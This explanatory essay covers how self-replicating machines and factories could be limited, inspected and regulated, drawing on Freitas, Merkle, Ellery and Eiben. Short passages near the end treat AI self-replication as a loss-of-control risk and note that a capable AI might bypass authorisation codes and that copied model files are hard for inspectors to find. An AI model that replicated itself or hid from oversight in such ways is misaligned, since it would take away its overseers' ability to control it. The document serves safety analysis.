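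Replicating machines would be detectable by the heat they release. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of them releases about 100 megajoules. To limit the resulting global warming to about 4 °C, the level he assumed climate scientists would notice at once, the machines would have to spread their replication over about 20 months. Faster replication would release heat more quickly and be easier to detect.

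Machines that float in the air and use sunlight and atmospheric gases to replicate would give the shortest warning. Starting from one machine, they could block all sunlight in two days. If people noticed them at 1% of the number needed to do this, 3.5 hours would remain. Much more sensitive dust monitors could extend the warning to about 14 hours. Freitas suggested catching the machines with fine nets carried by other tiny machines that would not replicate, but one sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours. He argued that the nets could still catch up because growth would slow once the replicating machines shaded one another, though the sky would be dark in the meantime.

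Nobody has built anything like these machines. Freitas thinks they would take long, deliberate work and are highly unlikely to arise by accident, so they would more plausibly start as a weapon than as a laboratory accident. He recommended research into defences, but a permanent defensive system would carry its own risks. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, compares such a system to an immune system and accepts that a skilled attacker could turn it against itself.

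*Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler that Jacobstein cites, argues that factories don't need general-purpose replicators that find their own energy. Specialised machines could each do one job on a production line, joining small parts into larger ones. If someone took one of these machines off the line, it would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The same is already true of a robot arm removed from a factory floor. Dangerous replicators are therefore unnecessary for manufacturing, but someone might still build them. Jacobstein thinks a determined group could do so, with considerable difficulty.

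Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* calls self-replication a poor criterion for judging whether machines might run out of control or be hijacked. This is partly right, because a system that can copy itself only from purified chemicals in a sealed plant may be less dangerous than an ordinary missile factory. But the time the machines take to double in number still determines how long people have to react.

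### Limits built into the machines

Freitas and Merkle list 137 properties in which replicators can differ, covering their inputs, structure, function and outputs. Jacobstein sees each property as a place where designers could add a safety control. The best-developed proposals restrict what goes into a copy or how many copies a machine can make.

#### Imported parts

A replicator that can't make one vital part stops multiplying soon after deliveries of that part end. Freitas and Merkle cite a gut bacterium that genetic engineers altered by removing the gene it needs to make thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacterium lives normally in the gut, where thymidine is available, but dies within 72 hours outside it.

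Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve* describes a design for a lunar replicator that people could control through two supplies of materials. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so the machines would need salt from Earth. Without it, they couldn't make magnets for their motors or replenish the chemicals they use to extract metals. They would also depend on a central supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium near the lunar south pole, which people could shut off separately from the salt.

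Central supply points become bottlenecks as the population of machines grows. Withholding a material also fails as a control if the machines find a substitute or another source, and Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt would not work on Mars.

Stockpiles weaken the control too. If N machines have enough imported parts for S more copies, they can still grow by a factor of 1 + S ÷ N after deliveries stop. A thousand spare sets of parts would let one machine become 1,001, but 10,000 machines could grow by only 10%. Keeping stocks small is therefore most important at the beginning. Existing machines would also keep working after a cut-off until they wore out.

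#### Instructions from outside

In a "broadcast architecture", a transmitter sends the machines each instruction as they need it. The machines don't contain a description of themselves, so they stop building when the transmissions stop. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a cell, whose nucleus sends out RNA that specifies which proteins the ribosomes make. In one experiment, blocking a single type of this RNA cut production of its protein by 98%.

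The machines also have to stop when they receive no signal. If they needed a command to stop, a broken receiver would leave them running. The televised robot-fighting competition BattleBots requires every robot to cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its radio signal.

This arrangement makes production depend on the radio link, and anyone who captures the transmitter controls every machine. Encryption helps with the second problem. It is harder to stop robots with capable AI from recording their instructions or working out for themselves how to build the parts. Ellery and Eiben would therefore fix the machines' neural networks in advance and give them receivers but no transmitters, so that they couldn't learn or pool their computing power. They acknowledge that some adjustment is necessary because no two circuits come out exactly alike. A ban on learning would be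 an even greater handicap for a general-purpose factory robot, which has to cope with new tasks.

#### Error checking

Error checking prevents changes in the description from passing to later generations. A machine can carry three copies of the description and take a majority vote, but this triples the memory it needs. Error-correcting codes use less memory. A standard code for spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols in each block. Spacecraft often use a second code as well, which doubles the length of the message and makes it 2.3 times the original. Ellery and Eiben point out that designers can keep adding layers until the error rate is as low as they like, if they have enough memory.

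Copying long instructions accurately requires a very low error rate. NASA's lunar factory would have had about 10¹² bits of instructions. If one bit in 10¹⁵ were still wrong after error correction, about one copy in 1,000 would contain an error.

A checksum could catch nearly all random changes to a machine's description. The machine calculates this short number from the whole description, and Freitas and Merkle suggest that the machine should refuse to build, or even destroy itself, if the number is wrong. With a good 64-bit checksum, a random change has only about one chance in 18 billion billion of going unnoticed. A checksum gives little protection against deliberate changes, because anyone who edits the description can calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature would be harder to forge, since it requires a secret key.

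A machine can also pass on faults without any change to its instructions. Phoenix, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, gives the example of a badly made robot arm that tends to build arms with the same defect. Checking the instructions wouldn't reveal the defect, so someone would have to measure the finished parts against a standard kept outside the population of machines.

#### Energy and feedstock

Designers could limit a replicator by making it depend on a fuel that doesn't occur in nature. For an ordinary factory, they could limit the electricity supply instead. NASA's lunar factory would use a nominal 1.7 megawatts for a working year to make one copy. A fixed supply of 17 megawatts would limit these factories to a total of ten copies a year, however many factories there were, so their growth would be linear.

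Replicating machines could be controlled by making them depend on a special fuel or by limiting their power. The fuel costs money, and the power limit leaves machinery idle. Neither method works if the machines can make their own solar panels. Freitas's airborne machines would need only sunlight and air, which nobody can withhold.

The choice of materials offers some protection. Freitas notes that aluminium, titanium and boron are far scarcer in living things than in rock, so machines made mostly of these elements would gain little from consuming plants and animals. Such machines could still do harm by covering the ground. He estimates that solar-powered machines made from rock could match the mass of all life on land in about 2.6 years.

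#### A limit on generations

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes a counter that stops the machines from reproducing after a set number of generations. Each machine's instructions have a row of blank memory cells attached. The machine physically removes one memory cell before it reproduces, and its offspring inherit the shorter row. Telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, act as a similar counter in human cells. They get shorter with each division, and most human cells can divide only about 50 times.

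If every machine makes r copies per generation, then after i generations the population is

P = (1 + r)^i.

If each machine makes two copies per generation, 13 generations produce 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, machines. If each makes one copy, it takes 20 generations to pass a million. The counter limits the final number of machines but not how quickly they multiply, and people who want more must supply a new seed.

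One broken counter could defeat the scheme. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells escape their limit on division by lengthening their telomeres, usually with an enzyme but in 10–15% of cancers by another method. If a counter failed only once in a million copies, a population of 1.6 million machines would have about an 80% chance of containing at least one without a limit. That machine's descendants would keep multiplying after the others had stopped.

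As a backup, Ellery suggests a computer virus that wipes a machine's control network if the machine tries to make a third copy in one generation. He warns that tiny metal whiskers might grow between the disconnected circuits and reconnect them.

### Faults that every copy shares

Ellery and Eiben recommend several layers of protection, like those that navies use against air attack. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million cases. But the failures may have a common cause, especially if the machines are identical.

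Exact copying prevents evolution, but it also reproduces any mistake in the original design. If each of 1,000 machines has an independent 1% chance of a serious defect, about ten will have one. If there is instead a 1% chance that their shared design is defective, usually none of the machines will be defective, but one time in 100 all of them will be. The average number of defective machines is the same, but only a shared fault is likely to disable every machine, or every off switch, at once. Software adds to the danger because one bad update can reach the whole population within hours.

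Using several independently designed models would reduce this risk, but the factories would have to make more kinds of parts, which makes closure harder to achieve. An easier precaution is to have a separate team design a simple off switch with no connection to the main computer.

### What control costs

Making the machines depend on an imported part gives people a way to stop them, but it slows growth if deliveries can't keep up. Suppose a company relies on a controlled part and its factories grow by 40% a year, while a rival makes the part itself and doubles every year. After five years, the company has grown 5.4-fold and the rival 32-fold. Competition between states would add to the pressure to give up such controls.

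The ideal part would be hard for the replicating system to make but easy for its supplier to make in large numbers. Chips are hard for the system to make, but today's chipmakers can't double their output every year for long. Authorisation codes would be much easier to supply, since issuing a million costs little more than issuing one. But a dishonest owner or a capable AI might bypass a code, whereas software can't replace a missing chip.

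Ellery and Eiben considered a stricter option, in which one central factory would build all the machines and none could copy itself. They rejected it as impractical because it would remove the exponential growth that makes replicators attractive.

Freitas and Merkle report a prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec that business competition would push automation to 100% of industry. When they wrote in 2004, partial automation was still more cost-effective than total automation. As long as that remains true, companies have a financial reason to keep people in their factories. The conflict between safety and profit becomes serious once AI and robots can do the last few jobs more cheaply than people.

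### Rules on replication

#### Physical replicators

The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, began drafting its nanotechnology guidelines at a workshop in 1999. According to Freitas and Merkle, who helped write them, the guidelines rule out artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They also call for audit trails, encrypted instructions and built-in expiry dates. The Foresight Institute says that compliance is voluntary and that companies could score themselves under a 2004 version.

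Voluntary rules have worked before. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and Jacobstein notes that privately funded laboratories kept submitting their plans for review even though they didn't have to. But the institutes paid for much of the research, which gave them influence that the Foresight Institute doesn't have.

Freitas and Merkle also want governments to ban replicators that could evolve or compete with living things for resources, and so are not "inherently safe". They oppose banning all molecular manufacturing research because they think a ban would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. Freitas had earlier proposed an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate by themselves, with an exception for computer simulations.

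In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that required a study of safety standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines, including their release into the environment. The bill would not have restricted such machines. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

These proposals were mostly about microscopic machines. An automated robot factory has to follow the usual rules on planning, pollution and machine safety, but those rules address harm from the factory itself, not how many more factories it could build.

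#### AI models

In March 2025 Pan and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all placed self-replication without human help at the highest risk level in their safety policies. But companies can change these policies. The following month, OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a group of risks that it studies but doesn't tie to fixed safety thresholds.

The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions models that copy themselves as a possible large-scale risk. The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, names self-replication as one way people could lose control of a model. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models have a legal duty to assess and reduce such risks. These rules apply to AI models and their developers, so they would not limit the growth of a robot factory.

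#### Trade in chips and robots

Export controls on chipmaking equipment already work much like control over an imported part. Controls on EUV machines are practical to enforce because ASML is the only supplier. Governments could attach further conditions to sales of advanced chips, such as reporting which factories and robots the chips will control.

But export controls target particular countries, so they would do nothing about runaway growth in a country that is free to buy. They also encourage the targeted countries to make their own equipment, and the controls stop working if those countries succeed. Controls on advanced chips also wouldn't cover the older chips that robots mostly use.

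American rules on radio approval restrict robot imports and so reduce the market for foreign robots, but they don't stop another country from building as many as it wants for its own factories. Approval could be more useful for setting safety conditions on both foreign and domestic robots. Regulators could require a separate off switch, signed software updates and a serial number that links each robot to the factory that made it.

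Jacobstein warns that people will ignore rules they consider too strict, and that countries that obey them could fall behind those that don't. This is a good reason to avoid broad restrictions on useful robots, but a weaker objection to requirements such as off switches and serial numbers, which would add little to a robot's cost and wouldn't slow its work.

### What inspectors could see

Factories are hard to hide because they take up land, use a lot of electricity, receive deliveries and give off heat. Freitas recommended using infrared satellites to monitor the Earth's surface continuously for unexplained hot spots. That would help find a secret factory, but it wouldn't show what a known factory was doing. A plant that sells its robots to shops looks much the same from above as one that sends them to build more plants. Inspectors would need sales records, serial numbers and regular visits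 to tell the two kinds of plant apart.

They would probably have time to investigate. If automated factories made up 1% of a country's industry and doubled every year, they would take 6.6 years to grow as large as all of its industry today.

AI models are much easier to hide. A 27 GB file fits on a memory card, and an inspector who deletes one copy can't prove there are no others. Running the model leaves more evidence, but on a single H100 it would draw less power than many electric kettles. Even the 140 kilowatts that the 5-trillion-parameter model needs would hardly stand out in a large commercial building.

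Tracking advanced chips would be more practical, since their few makers can record each buyer. A register of large purchases would help inspectors find unauthorised data centres and unusually fast-growing robot factories. It would not cover small models running on the billions of phones, computers and televisions that people already own.
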